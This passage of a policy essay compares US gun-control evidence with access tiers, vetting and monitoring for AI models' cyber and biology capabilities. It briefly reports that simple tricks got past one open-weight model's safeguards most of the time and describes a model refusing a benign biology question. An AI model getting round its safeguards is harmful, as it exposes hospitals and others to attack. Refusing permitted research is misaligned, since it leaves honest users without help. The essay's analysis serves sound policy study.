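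The closed models may also be improving more slowly in biology than in cyber. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's newest flagship before its November release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. If closed models have levelled off, open-weight models will catch up more easily. The tests may instead have become too easy to show further progress.

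A company that has to plan now could start from the general gap of about four months, but should treat that as a guess. Before relying on it, the company should pay for a test like the one AISI ran for cyber, in which old closed models and new open-weight ones attempt the same biology tasks.

### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

The developer of an open-weight model can't vet its users after release, but it can decide what the model learns beforehand. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. It removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. These are the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

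| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

In the test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model gets a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model chooses. The programs include the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that many servers use.

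The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, which could matter in an attack that needs several exploits in a row. But the released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, which suggests that most of its hacking ability comes from general programming skill. A developer probably can't remove much more of its hacking ability without making the model worse at programming.

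An attacker could also use DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which is open-weight too and did better on Moonshot's test. One developer's restraint doesn't help much unless its competitors show the same restraint, just as a strict state can't do much about guns from the state next door. Someone with enough computing power could also retrain Kimi K3.1 Pro on the missing material, although that would be expensive for such a large model.

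Moonshot said it didn't want an open-weight release to extend the limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. In effect, Moonshot was promising only that attackers wouldn't get these abilities from it until three months after closed models had them.

### How much time an access tier buys

If an open-weight model will match a restricted one in six months, the tier protects that capability for about six months. Whether this is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can act.

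Take the hospital software from earlier, and suppose that a new closed model able to find and exploit the flaw comes out on 1 January. Only approved customers can use it for that. The hospital's security team finds the flaw by 1 February, the software's maker issues a fix on 1 April, and hospitals have installed it by 1 June. These dates are invented. The result depends on the gap:

| Months behind | Open-weight model catches up | Result for the hospitals |
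|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 April | Exposed for two months |
| 4 | 1 May | Exposed for one month |
| 7 | 1 August | Safe with two months to spare |
| 10 | 1 November | Safe with five months to spare |

Across the range of gaps that researchers have measured, the tier could prevent this attack or only postpone it. The outcome depends as much on how quickly defenders act as on how quickly open-weight developers progress. If hospitals installed the fix a month sooner, a four-month gap would be just long enough to prevent the attack. Slow approvals also use up this time. Anthropic's two-week target for Red Team Access would take about an eighth of a four-month gap.

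Issuing a fix can even help attackers if users don't install it quickly. Open-source projects often publish a fix in their code before the update reaches users, and anyone can study it to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser before users had the updates, for about $1,000 each. If defenders use a head start to find and fix thousands of flaws, the published fixes can therefore also help attackers exploit those flaws in software that hasn't been updated.

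The tier becomes much weaker, though not useless, when the open-weight model arrives. In an earlier example, vetting stopped about 23% of would-be attackers, assuming that half of those refused had no good alternative. If an open-weight model cut that share from half to a tenth, vetting would stop only 4.5%. A newer closed model may by then have abilities that the open-weight one lacks, and the same calculation starts again for those abilities.

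### Whether the time is worth the burden

The best case for restricting access is what happened with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave it to selected defenders in April 2026, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits on its own. The defenders therefore had a head start of more than four months. It may have been longer, since Barry's estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early in the year, before Mythos Preview.

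Fasano and his co-authors work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its restrictions helped and that a free competitor is dangerous. They also found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. That result is easy to believe because Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop the British and American testers from attempting attacks either.

Z.ai, by contrast, argues that open-source developers and smaller security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, instead of depending on a few closed-model companies, as Baptista and Chen reported. Even so, Z.ai planned to hold back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while it tested the safeguards and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough to fix some urgent flaws, but most hospitals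 would struggle to install an update in that time.

Critics of restriction have a good example in Hugging Face, which used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's test models attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't change its defenses that quickly.

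Biologists have a similar complaint. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes asking AI models how a plant chemical breaks open human cells, a step that lets a laboratory look for microbes in a patient's sample. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 refused to answer on biosecurity grounds. Four open-weight models answered, and an expert scored the best answers from two of them at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Opus 5. This was one question with one grader, and it is weak evidence about dangerous work. But the refusal inconvenienced an honest researcher and would have delayed an attacker by a few minutes.

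Both sides have a point, because vetting becomes less useful as a capability gets older. While only closed models have the capability, vetting can keep it from many attackers. Once a good open-weight model has it, attackers can use that model without being vetted, while honest customers of closed models still have to fill in forms or accept refusals. Some attackers still pay for resold access to closed models, so open-weight models aren't a perfect substitute yet.

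An AI company could deal with this for cyber tasks by giving each restriction a review date. It might test the best open-weight models every three months, and move a task to a lower access tier, or open it to everyone, once those models can do it reliably and cheaply. If the company opened a task too early, it could partly correct the mistake by restricting the task again.

Biology calls for more caution. Defenders can't patch the human immune system as they would software, so a few months' delay helps them less. One attacker could also do far more harm. Written tests may miss the most important help a model can give, such as working out why a virus won't grow. A company could reasonably relax its rules on routine questions like the one about human cells, but keep restricting help with growing and modifying dangerous viruses even after open-weight models catch up on the tests.

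## Storage rules, waiting periods and age limits

Background checks are meant to pick out dangerous people, but some of the gun rules with the best evidence behind them don't try to do that. Storage laws and higher minimum ages, which both have RAND's top rating for some outcomes, apply to people regardless of their criminal record. Waiting periods, rated slightly lower, delay honest and dishonest buyers alike.

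These rules can work without screening anyone because much of the harm from guns doesn't come from criminals. Just over half of US gun deaths are suicides, according to RAND, and a suicidal crisis usually doesn't appear in a criminal record. Background checks also don't screen young children who find a gun at home.

Storage laws can also affect many more guns than rules on new sales. Americans own between 265 million and 393 million guns and buy about 15 million a year, so a rule on new sales covers only about 4–6% as many guns in a year as a rule on all guns already owned.

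### Locking up guns

Storage laws meant to keep guns from children vary a lot. The weakest punish an adult only for giving a child a gun. Stricter ones apply if a child gets hold of a carelessly stored gun, or in some states only if the child then fires it. The strictest apply if a child could have got the gun, even if no child did.

*Child Access Prevention Firearm Laws and Firearm Fatalities Among Children* (Azad, Monuteaux and colleagues, 2020) compared death rates among children under 15 across states from 1991 to 2016. According to Daily Nurse, gun homicides were 15% lower, suicides 12% lower and accidental deaths 13% lower in states where adults were liable if a child got and used a gun.

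All three fell by nearly the same amount, which is odd because a locked cabinet should prevent accidents but can't stop an adult who knows the combination from shooting a child. The similar figures suggest that part of the difference came from something about those states other than their storage laws. The results for the strictest laws are closer to what locked storage should produce. The Center for Health Journalism's *Q&A* reports that accidental deaths were 59% lower under those laws, compared with 29% for all gun deaths among children.

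The results for the whole population are harder to explain. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* linked storage laws to 9% fewer gun homicides (95% interval 0–17%) but only 2% fewer gun suicides, which could easily be chance. A law meant to protect children at home would more obviously reduce suicides than homicides. Locked guns are harder to steal, which might explain some of the fall in homicides, but the study didn't test this.

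Oliphant, Degli Esposti and colleagues (2026), in *Child access prevention laws and firearm storage in the US*, say it is unclear whether the laws change how people store their guns. Storage does seem to matter. A 2005 study, cited by Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.*, found that young people were much less likely to kill themselves in homes that kept guns unloaded and stored ammunition separately. But careful parents may differ from careless ones in other ways.

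### Waiting a few days for a gun

As of January 2024, six states and the District of Columbia required a waiting period for all gun purchases, and four more states required one for certain types of gun, according to *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults*. The waiting periods ranged from 3 to 14 days.

The argument for a waiting period is that many people act on impulses that pass. *Age and Suicide Impulsivity* (Donohue, Cai and Ravi, 2023) cites research that periods of intense suicidal thinking last only a few hours on average. About 90% of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, a far higher share than with other methods, according to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* (Purtle, Mauri and colleagues, 2025). Only about 10% of people who survive an attempt later die by suicide, according to Joshua Robinson, a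 researcher quoted by the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Keeping a gun from someone during a short crisis could therefore prevent their suicide rather than only delay it.

In interviews described in *Representing suicide*, people talked about suicide more as a project that took planning, often with roots far in the past, than as an impulse. A waiting period of a few days would do less to prevent suicides of this kind.

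Researchers have tested waiting periods by following states that adopted or dropped them. *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) uses every change in state law from 1970 to 2014. It also includes a separate test on 1994–98, when the Brady Act temporarily imposed a five-day wait on 19 states. This test is useful because Congress, not the states, decided when the wait began. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun* (Edwards, Nesson and colleagues, 2018) examines whether a state had a delay and how long it was. Like Luca and Donohue, Edwards and Nesson counted delays caused by licensing.

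| Study | Change in gun suicides | Change in homicides |
|---|---|---|
| Luca and colleagues, 1970–2014 | −7% to −11% | −17% (gun homicides) |
| Luca and colleagues, Brady Act wait | −6% | −17% (gun homicides) |
| Edwards and colleagues | −2% to −5% | No significant change |
| Donohue and colleagues | −3.3% | Not studied |
| *State Policies Regulating Firearms* | −2% (−9 to +6) | −1% (−13 to +14) (gun homicides) |
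| Hadah and colleagues | −12% | Not studied |

The smaller suicide estimates are more believable. Luca's suicide result disappeared when the model included a separate long-term trend for each state. Donohue's team estimated a 7% fall using the traditional method, which can use states that have already changed their law as a comparison group. A newer method that avoids this gave a 3.3% fall, which was significant only at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%.

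Hadah's 12% figure has bigger problems. When states dropped their waiting periods, gun suicides rose by 4.5%, but suicides by other means rose by 12.6%. Ending a waiting period for guns shouldn't increase suicides by other means, so something else was probably raising suicides in those states. The study also estimates 0.92 fewer gun suicides per 100,000 people overall, but 14.4 fewer per 100,000 white people. White people are most of the US population, so those two figures can't both be right if they measure the same thing. Hadah and colleagues urge caution about the size of the subgroup effects.

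A 2025 study by Arnold and Priestley falls in between, with about 5% fewer gun suicides and 2% fewer suicides overall, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates* (2026). Guns account for slightly more than half of US suicides, so a 5% fall in gun suicides should cut the total by about 2.5% if nobody switched methods. The actual fall was close to that, so most of the people whom the wait kept from using a gun apparently didn't die by another method. The effect was largest in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a wait, as we would expect if some buyers drive across the border.

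A waiting period probably prevents about 2–5% of gun suicides. It can't do much for someone who already has a gun or whose risk lasts longer than the wait. Cummings and Koepsell, in *The Association Between the Purchase of a Handgun and Homicide or Suicide*, found that handgun buyers had 1.9 times the usual risk of suicide and 2.2 times the usual risk of being murdered, and that both risks stayed high for more than five years.

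### Do waiting periods prevent murders?

If waiting periods work by interrupting impulses, they should prevent some murders, but only those committed by people who are suddenly angry, don't already have a gun and would buy one from a shop. These should be a small share of murders, since only 7% of prisoners who had a gun during their crime had bought it in their own name from a licensed dealer.

Luca's estimate of 17% is much too large to fit easily with the prison survey, especially for the Brady Act wait, which applied only to sales by licensed dealers. Killers may differ from other armed prisoners, and some murders happen soon after a purchase. But for a five-day delay at gun shops to prevent one gun murder in six, impulsive legal purchases would have to be far more common among killers than the survey suggests. Luca and colleagues found no significant effect on murders without guns, which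 gives their estimate some support, but their main method is the type that exaggerated the suicide effect in Donohue's data.

Koenig and Schindler (2023), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*, give a more plausible figure. They studied a six-month rush to buy guns in 2012 and 2013. Handgun sales rose less in states that delayed purchases, and homicide rates there were about 2% lower than in other states. The difference came mainly from fewer impulsive assaults, and the pattern suggested less domestic violence, both of which the theory predicts. But results from such an unusual period may not hold in ordinary years.

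RAND rates the evidence that waiting periods reduce homicides as moderate. That rating is reasonable for the direction of the effect, but the reduction is probably closer to 2% than to 17%.

### Raising the purchase age

A higher minimum age keeps young people from buying guns for a few years. The theory is again about impulsiveness, and Donohue's results offer some support. Purchase delays cut gun suicides by 6.1% among people aged 21 to 34, but by only 2–3% among older adults, and that smaller effect could be due to chance. Hadah and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with a 40% fall among people over 55, but that estimate wasn't statistically significant.

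*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* linked minimum-age laws to 6% fewer gun suicides (from 14% fewer to 2% more) and 4% fewer gun homicides (from 17% fewer to 11% more). The suicide figure is surprisingly large given that it covers people of all ages and the laws restrict only the young. It is stronger evidence that the laws reduce gun suicides than that the reduction is as large as 6%.

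Purtle and colleagues describe a study in which suicides rose by 16% when people turned 21. They treat this as evidence about alcohol, since 21 is the legal drinking age. But people can also buy a handgun from a licensed dealer at 21, so the study can't fully separate the effects of alcohol access from those of handgun access.

Age studies can also mislead. After Missouri let 19-year-olds carry concealed guns, the 32% rise in gun suicides mentioned earlier was among people aged 14 to 18, who were still too young to carry legally. *Association of Changes in Missouri Firearm Laws* (Bhatt, Wang and colleagues, 2020) found a rise of only 7% among those aged 19 to 24. If the law had been the main cause, the older group should have seen the bigger increase.

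Age limits are probably the least useful of the three rules for AI. OpenAI already restricts individual Daybreak accounts to adults, and the strongest evidence for raising the minimum age to buy a gun is about suicide, which has little to do with hacking or making a biological weapon.

### What a delay could do for AI access

Like the wait for a licence, a three-day wait for AI access would be a minor nuisance to someone who has been planning an attack for weeks. Robinson's colleagues similarly noted that people tend to plan mass shootings for longer than typical homicides.

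An employee who has just been fired might attack on impulse but may already have access. In that case, making new customers wait wouldn't help, just as a waiting period doesn't help when the gun is already in the house.

A delay can still be useful if a reviewer uses the time to check the applicant. The Brady Act's five-day wait gave local police time to check the buyer, and many states dropped their waits after the instant check made them unnecessary for this. Similarly, an organisation that applies for Red Team Access and qualifies for Defense Access, the lower tier, can use that tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application. Anthropic could compare what the applicant does in those weeks with the security work it described. This might catch a careless attacker, but not one patient enough to behave well until the review was over.

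### Locking up a login

Safe storage has a closer counterpart in AI, which is protecting an approved customer's login. Both are meant to stop anyone but the approved person from gaining access.

Gun cabinets and AI logins face different threats, though. A gun cabinet mainly has to stop a child or visitor who happens to be nearby. The nearest equivalent for AI access is a colleague who sits down at an unlocked laptop. But a login also has to withstand professional thieves anywhere in the world, and studies of gun storage provide little evidence about that threat.

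One common way to steal a login is phishing. The thief sends the user to a fake login page, the user types in a password and a one-time code, and the thief quickly enters both on the real page. Phishing-resistant login replaces the code with a secret held on a device that responds only to the real site. The device can be a hardware key, which plugs into a computer. OpenAI has a hardware-key rule for trusted cyber users.

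Software often connects to a model with an API key, which is effectively a long password. Anyone who copies the key can use it. If the customer replaces the key every seven days, one stolen at a random moment will work for another three and a half days on average. That is long enough to do damage, but replacing the key weekly is much better than letting it work until somebody notices the theft.

These are the main protections that Anthropic requires from organisations in its cyber programme:

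| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | At least two forms of proof; phishing-resistant from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant | Phishing-resistant, with one central login system |
| API keys | Replaced at least every seven days; long-lived keys banned from 15 December | Replaced at least every seven days | Replaced at least every seven days |
| Devices | No specific rule | Controlled by the organisation | Managed, with malware protection |
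| Network | No specific rule | Controls on outgoing connections | Controls on outgoing connections |

Anthropic's own developer console has a stricter rule for the top two tiers, whose customers must turn API keys off completely. Defense Access customers will have to do the same from 15 December. Anthropic recommends using Workload Identity Federation instead, in which software proves its identity through the platform it runs on and gets a temporary credential.

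The device rules address a weakness that a better login doesn't. Malware on a laptop may be able to take over the session after the real user has logged in, and a hardware key won't stop it.

Anthropic's software can enforce some of these rules. For example, a group of users can't turn on its approved access in the console until its API key settings meet the requirements. For other rules, such as who controls the laptops, the organisation attests that it complies. Gun storage research suggests some caution about these attestations. Hadah and colleagues cite work showing that teenagers may think they can get at a gun even when their parents report storing it safely. A customer's security chief could also be sincerely mistaken about what happens on the team's laptops.

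No study has yet measured whether these login rules reduce misuse. The change on 15 December gives Anthropic a chance to find out, because Red Team Access already requires phishing-resistant login and Defense Access doesn't. Anthropic could compare the change in stolen accounts among Defense customers with the change among Red Team customers, as in a difference-in-differences study of a gun law. The comparison would be rough because some customers will switch early, known thefts may be rare, and Anthropic can count only detected thefts.

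Stricter logins may also make it harder to resell access. An approved user can send a password to 45 people in one message, but can't do that with a hardware key. No login rule, however, would stop a reseller from logging in normally and typing in other people's requests.

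## Enforcement after access is granted

Secure logins don't stop an approved user who turns malicious, just as background checks don't stop a gun owner who becomes dangerous after the sale. Someone has to notice the danger and act on it, which often doesn't happen with guns.

### Lying on the form

A knowingly false answer on Form 4473 is a felony, but the federal government almost never prosecutes anyone after a denied sale. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted the prosecutions that followed one year's denials in GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2018). The table compares them with the FBI's figures for 2023:

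| | Fiscal year 2017 | Calendar year 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales denied by the FBI | 112,090 | 116,587 |
| Cases sent to ATF field offices | 12,710 | 9,009 |
| People prosecuted | 12 (by June 2018) | 14 (by the end of 2023) |

Prosecutors brought about one case for every 9,300 denials in the first year and one for every 8,300 in the second. Some of those denials probably led to prosecutions later, since federal gun cases can stay open for years. Courts convicted five people in 2023, three of them for making false statements to a dealer.

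Officials gave GAO several reasons. ATF field offices said the number of cases had more than doubled since 2011 and took up a lot of staff time. Federal officials said these prosecutions could take significant effort and do little for public safety compared with other cases involving gun violence. State prosecutors found it hard to prove that buyers knew they were prohibited.

Refusing the sale seems to do some good by itself, so the background check is useful even when the prosecution rate is low. But a prohibited person risks very little by trying a shop first.

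States can prosecute far more of these cases if they choose to. Ten of the 13 states GAO examined didn't investigate or prosecute denials, but one of the other three reported about 470 convictions in 2017, nearly 40 times the number of federal prosecutions nationwide. GAO didn't measure whether that state had less gun crime as a result.

Since September 2022, the FBI has had to alert local police within 24 hours when it denies a sale, but the police don't have to act on the alerts. The FBI sent alerts about 124,412 checks in 2023.

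### Inspecting dealers

Background checks also work only if dealers run them. ATF inspected 8,472 licensees in the year to September 2025, according to its *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*. That was 1,224 fewer than the year before, according to Smoking Gun, a site that campaigns against the gun industry. At the 2025 pace, ATF would need about 15 years to reach every licensee, or about nine if it skipped collectors.

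Just over half of the inspections found no violations. The rest found some serious ones, including 23,415 failures to get a completed Form 4473 and 7,134 failures to check or record the buyer's ID. These are counts of individual violations, so a few careless shops could account for many of them.

ATF rarely revokes a gun dealer's licence. In 2021 it began a "zero tolerance" policy of revoking the licences of dealers who wilfully broke the law, and revocations rose from fewer than 50 a year to 183 in 2024. Even then, only about 2% of the dealers it inspected lost their licences, according to ProPublica.

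ATF (2025) replaced that policy in May 2025, saying it had penalised dealers for simple mistakes such as leaving their licence number off a form. Inspectors must now consider a dealer's intent and history, and whether the dealer reported the problem. ATF revoked 56 licences in 2025, and the government invited dealers who had lost theirs to reapply. One Arizona shop had lost its licence after four inspections in five years found many violations. A co-owner got a new one in July 2025 under a slightly different business name.

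ATF also has fewer inspectors. About 125 of its roughly 800 took early retirement in 2025, and the agency told inspectors to spend at least six hours a week on immigration. An inspector who left told ProPublica that his Baltimore team had shrunk from ten people to six.

It's too early to say how the reversal has affected violence. Homicides fell after the crackdown began, but they fell again in 2025 after the government ended it. Trafficked guns can take up to about three years to turn up at a crime scene, so any harm may not show up until 2027 or 2028.

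### Taking guns from violent partners

Federal law bans people under certain domestic violence restraining orders from having guns, but it doesn't explicitly require them to hand over guns they already own, so some states have added that requirement.

Zeoli, McCourt and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of the Strength of Legal Firearms Restrictions*, compared killings of intimate partners in 45 states from 1980 to 2013. These are the differences from states without a restraining-order ban of their own, with 95% intervals:

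| Type of state ban | All partner homicides | Partner homicides with a gun |
|---|---|---|
| Any ban | −10% (−17 to −3) | −13% (−22 to −3) |
| With a surrender rule | −12% (−19 to −3) | −16% (−26 to −4) |
| Without a surrender rule | −7% (−15 to +1) | −8% (−18 to +3) |
| Covers temporary orders | −13% (−23 to −2) | −16% (−29 to −1) |
| Doesn't cover temporary orders | −3% (−12 to +7) | −5% (−16 to +7) |

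A court can issue a temporary order before the accused person has had a hearing. The period before the hearing may be especially dangerous, so bans that cover temporary orders might work better.

The table is good evidence that the bans help but weaker evidence that surrender rules make them work better. The intervals with and without a surrender rule overlap a great deal. The study also tested each feature in a separate model, so a state whose ban has both a surrender rule and temporary orders counts towards both results.

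At least one of the model's results is hard to believe. It linked gun bans for people convicted of misdemeanour stalking to 16% *more* partner homicides. It also linked bans for violent misdemeanants to 23% fewer partner homicides, whereas the county study described earlier linked similar bans to more gun homicides overall. The two studies measured different outcomes, which could explain some of that contrast, but such a large gap is a reason not to take either number too literally.

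Siegel and others also found that gun homicides of partners were 14% lower in states with a surrender rule, but found no significant fall in states with only a ban, according to the Los Angeles Times (2017). But *State Firearm Relinquishment Laws and Their Effects* (Oliphant, 2023) found no strong evidence that surrender rules reduce violent deaths.

One reason for the mixed results may be that courts and police often don't enforce the rules. *Gun violence in intimate partner violence* cites a survey of victims who had asked for protection orders. Only about 10% said a judge had ordered their partner to surrender guns. When judges did order it, victims were more likely to report that the partner had given up all the guns or that police had taken them.

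Many states' laws also lack provisions that would make surrender more likely, according to *State efforts to enforce firearm dispossession through relinquishment laws*. Some don't require the court to order surrender, demand proof that the guns are gone, or authorise police to collect them. In such a state, a violent partner might be able to keep a pistol by saying he has sold it.

Surrender rules probably strengthen a ban on having a gun when someone enforces them, because the ban can't do much if the gun stays in the house. The studies don't establish how much surrender rules add.

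### California's list of armed and prohibited people

Everytown's *Require Prohibited People to Turn in Their Guns* estimates that 173,000 US gun owners become prohibited from having guns each year. Most states would struggle to find them, because a background check covers a single purchase and a 1986 law prevents the federal government from creating a gun registry.

California keeps its own records of gun sales. Its software checks the people in those records against new convictions, restraining orders and other disqualifying events, and state agents visit prohibited people who still seem to have guns. California authorities removed more than 23,000 guns from prohibited people between 2014 and 2021, or roughly 2,900 a year.

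The state has had trouble keeping up. At the start of 2022 it still had about 24,000 people on its list. Agents couldn't readily act on many of them, because some had moved away and others couldn't be found. The records also miss guns bought illegally or made at home.

The programme is a useful test of how hard it is to withdraw access to a gun. California knows who many of the people barred from having guns are, often knows which guns they bought, and has the legal power to take the guns, but it still has to send agents to each address.

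### Orders for people who haven't committed a crime

A court can use an extreme-risk order to temporarily take guns from someone with no disqualifying record. Everytown's *Extreme Risk Laws Save Lives* reports that 22 states have such laws.

*Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States* (Swanson, Zeoli and colleagues, 2024) examined 4,583 orders. It estimated that they saved one life for every 17 issued, according to Medical Xpress's *Temporarily removing firearms from people at risk of harm saves lives* (2024). That would be about 270 lives. The estimate depends on an assumption about how many people under these orders would have attempted suicide with a gun if they had kept it.

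A larger study found a less clear result. *Extreme risk protection order policies and suicide risk among handgun owners* used a difference-in-differences design and records on more than 38 million registered voters in California. It linked the state's law to 4.2 fewer suicides per 100,000 handgun owners, but the uncertainty interval ran from 9.7 fewer to about one more.

These results are compatible, because courts issue few orders. People filed 391 petitions in Michigan in 2024. If courts had granted all of them and every 17 orders had prevented one suicide, the law would have prevented about 23 suicides in a state of ten million people. That would be well worth doing, but the effect would be hard to detect in a study of the whole state.

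Use of these laws varies a lot between states. Everytown reports 40.5 cases per 100,000 people in Connecticut, compared with 2.4 petitions per 100,000 in Minnesota in the first year of its law. A state can't expect much benefit from a law that few people use.

### A licence holder at Bondi Beach

On 14 December 2025, a father and son shot dead 15 people at a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney, according to police. The father had a firearms licence and six registered guns. Australia's domestic intelligence agency had looked into the son in 2019 because of his associates and found no sign that he was an ongoing threat. The state of New South Wales issued the father's licence in 2023.

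Australia's licensing rules are much stricter than a US background check, but a licence there could last five years before renewal. Later that month, New South Wales cut this to two years and limited most owners to four guns. The federal government set up a royal commission in January 2026 and asked it for a final report by the first anniversary of the attack.

More frequent reviews could catch a licence holder who has become dangerous, but only if the reviewer has the right information. In this case the licence belonged to the father and the earlier concern was about his son, so a review that searched only the father's criminal record could have missed that concern. Even a reviewer who knew about the 2019 investigation would have seen that the agency had found no ongoing threat, so these facts don't show that a review would have prevented the attack.

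AI companies could face a similar problem when an approved customer's owners or staff change. A security firm might get Red Team Access and then be sold, or hire a new head of testing. Anthropic says it can review a customer's access at any time, but its programme page doesn't set a renewal date. It would be sensible to repeat the vetting every year or two, and whenever an organisation changes hands.

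### Watching approved AI customers

An AI company can keep watching customers after it approves them, which a gun dealer can't. These are the rules in the two main cyber programmes:

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records of use | Required by default | Approval doesn't exempt a customer |
| Exemptions | Organisations already exempt for Fable or Mythos models can use the programme internally without retention | Customers have to arrange an exemption separately |
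| Users per organisation | No default limit for Defense Access, 75 for Red Team Access, 25 for Specialized Access | No limit on the programme page |
| Withdrawing access | Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies | No specific rule on the programme page |

The exemptions protect customers if someone breaks into the AI company's records. A bank's requests, for example, might describe unfixed flaws in its payment system, which a thief could use to attack the bank. But an exemption also makes it harder for the AI company to investigate a malicious employee at the bank.

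AI companies have ways to reduce this conflict. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage that they control. OpenAI requires customers with an exemption to set up what it calls Private Safety Processing before they use GPT-6 Cyber. These arrangements may protect customers' secrets better than ordinary retention, but they can help catch misuse only if the AI company can still see enough to notice it.

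Retention exemptions can also give access to some of the customers Anthropic can monitor least. Anthropic normally requires that its staff be able to review requests flagged by its software, but Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude, doesn't support this yet. For now, Anthropic therefore offers the programme on Bedrock only to organisations with a retention exemption.

Seat limits make monitoring easier because there are fewer people to watch. But they don't limit how much each person does, and one user can run many AI agents at once. A company worried about misuse should probably also look for sudden jumps in activity.

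Monitoring approved customers is harder than monitoring the public, because a legitimate red team's requests are supposed to look like an attack. As a made-up example, suppose 10,000 approved users each send 200 requests a week and software flags one request in 1,000, producing 2,000 flags a week. If staff followed up on only 8% of them, about the share of denied gun sales that ATF sends to its field offices, they would look at 160 and leave 1,840. An AI company that adds more monitoring without hiring people to follow up on the flags could end up in the same position as ATF.

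Some ATF staff worried that the harsh penalties under "zero tolerance" would make honest gun dealers less willing to report suspicious buyers. OpenAI similarly relies on institutions with biology access to report suspected misuse. If it cut off a university after the university reported a student, other institutions might stop reporting. It would be better to suspend the student at once and remove the institution only if it had been careless or had hidden the problem.

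Removing an individual's access also depends on the customer reporting that the person has left or become a risk. Anthropic's highest cyber tier requires a central login system, so an employer that disables a dismissed employee's main account should also cut off their access to the model. A lower-tier customer without such a system might dismiss an employee but forget to remove their access, much as a court can ban a violent partner from having guns without making sure he hands them over.

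Neither company states on its programme page how many approved customers it has removed or reported to police. Congress requires a yearly report on denied gun sales, so the public can see that 116,587 denials led to 14 indictments in 2023. AI companies could similarly publish how many customers they approved, investigated, removed and reported. A low number of removals could mean either good vetting or poor monitoring, and the number of investigations would help readers judge which.

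### What withdrawal can't undo

Unlike confiscating someone's gun, which stops that person from firing it again, closing an AI account leaves the customer with everything the model has already produced.

If a dishonest employee at an approved testing firm gets a working attack on the hospital X-ray software and Anthropic closes the account two days later, the employee can still use the attack, sell it or adapt it for other software. They may also have learned enough to write the next one with a weaker model. If the attacker is already inside a hospital's network, closing the account won't get them out.

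Anthropic's records could still limit the damage by showing which flaw the employee had found. Anthropic could then warn the software's maker, and the hospitals could install a fix. This is a strong reason to keep records even when Anthropic is confident that it can close accounts quickly. If nobody kept the request because of a retention exemption, Anthropic might know that something had gone wrong but not what to fix.

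Enforcement needs to be faster for AI access than for gun licences. Renewing licences every five years is too slow to catch a dangerous gun owner, and even a daily review may be too slow to stop an AI agent that can search many programs for flaws overnight. For the most dangerous cyber requests, a company may need software that automatically pauses the account until a person reviews it. These pauses would sometimes interrupt legitimate tests, so the company would also need staff who can restore access quickly.

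Unlike a software flaw, which can be patched, biological knowledge can't be taken back once a model has explained to a user why a dangerous virus won't grow. The user still has to get the virus and the equipment and do the laboratory work, which could take weeks or months. Police could use records of the conversation to step in during that time, but only if someone at the company recognises the danger and reports it. Closing the account without telling anyone would stop the model from helping further but leave the person free to carry on.

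## What access controls cost legitimate users and what defenders gain

Most people who want a gun or a model's help with sensitive work mean no harm, so they bear most of the burden of checks. At a gun shop, that burden is usually small because most buyers get an answer immediately.

### Permit costs and wrongful denials

A permit takes more time and money. In Maryland, the state police have up to 30 days to decide on a handgun licence. The licence costs about $10 a year over its ten-year term, but the buyer has to pay the full amount before getting the first gun. Someone on a low wage who would lose a day's pay to attend the safety course may give up. If permits work partly by deterring straw buyers, they probably deter some honest buyers for the same reason, and studies that count gun deaths don't measure that effect.

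The check also blocks some eligible buyers by mistake. In 2023, the FBI overturned about one denial for every 19 it issued. The number of mistakes could be higher, because the FBI received only about one challenge for every five denials. Many of the people who didn't challenge presumably knew they were prohibited, but others may have decided that a gun wasn't worth the trouble.

A state record was incomplete in 22% of the successful challenges, and FBI staff had made the wrong decision in another 8%. The FBI also lists 68 cases in which the person in an immigration record turned out to be a US citizen.

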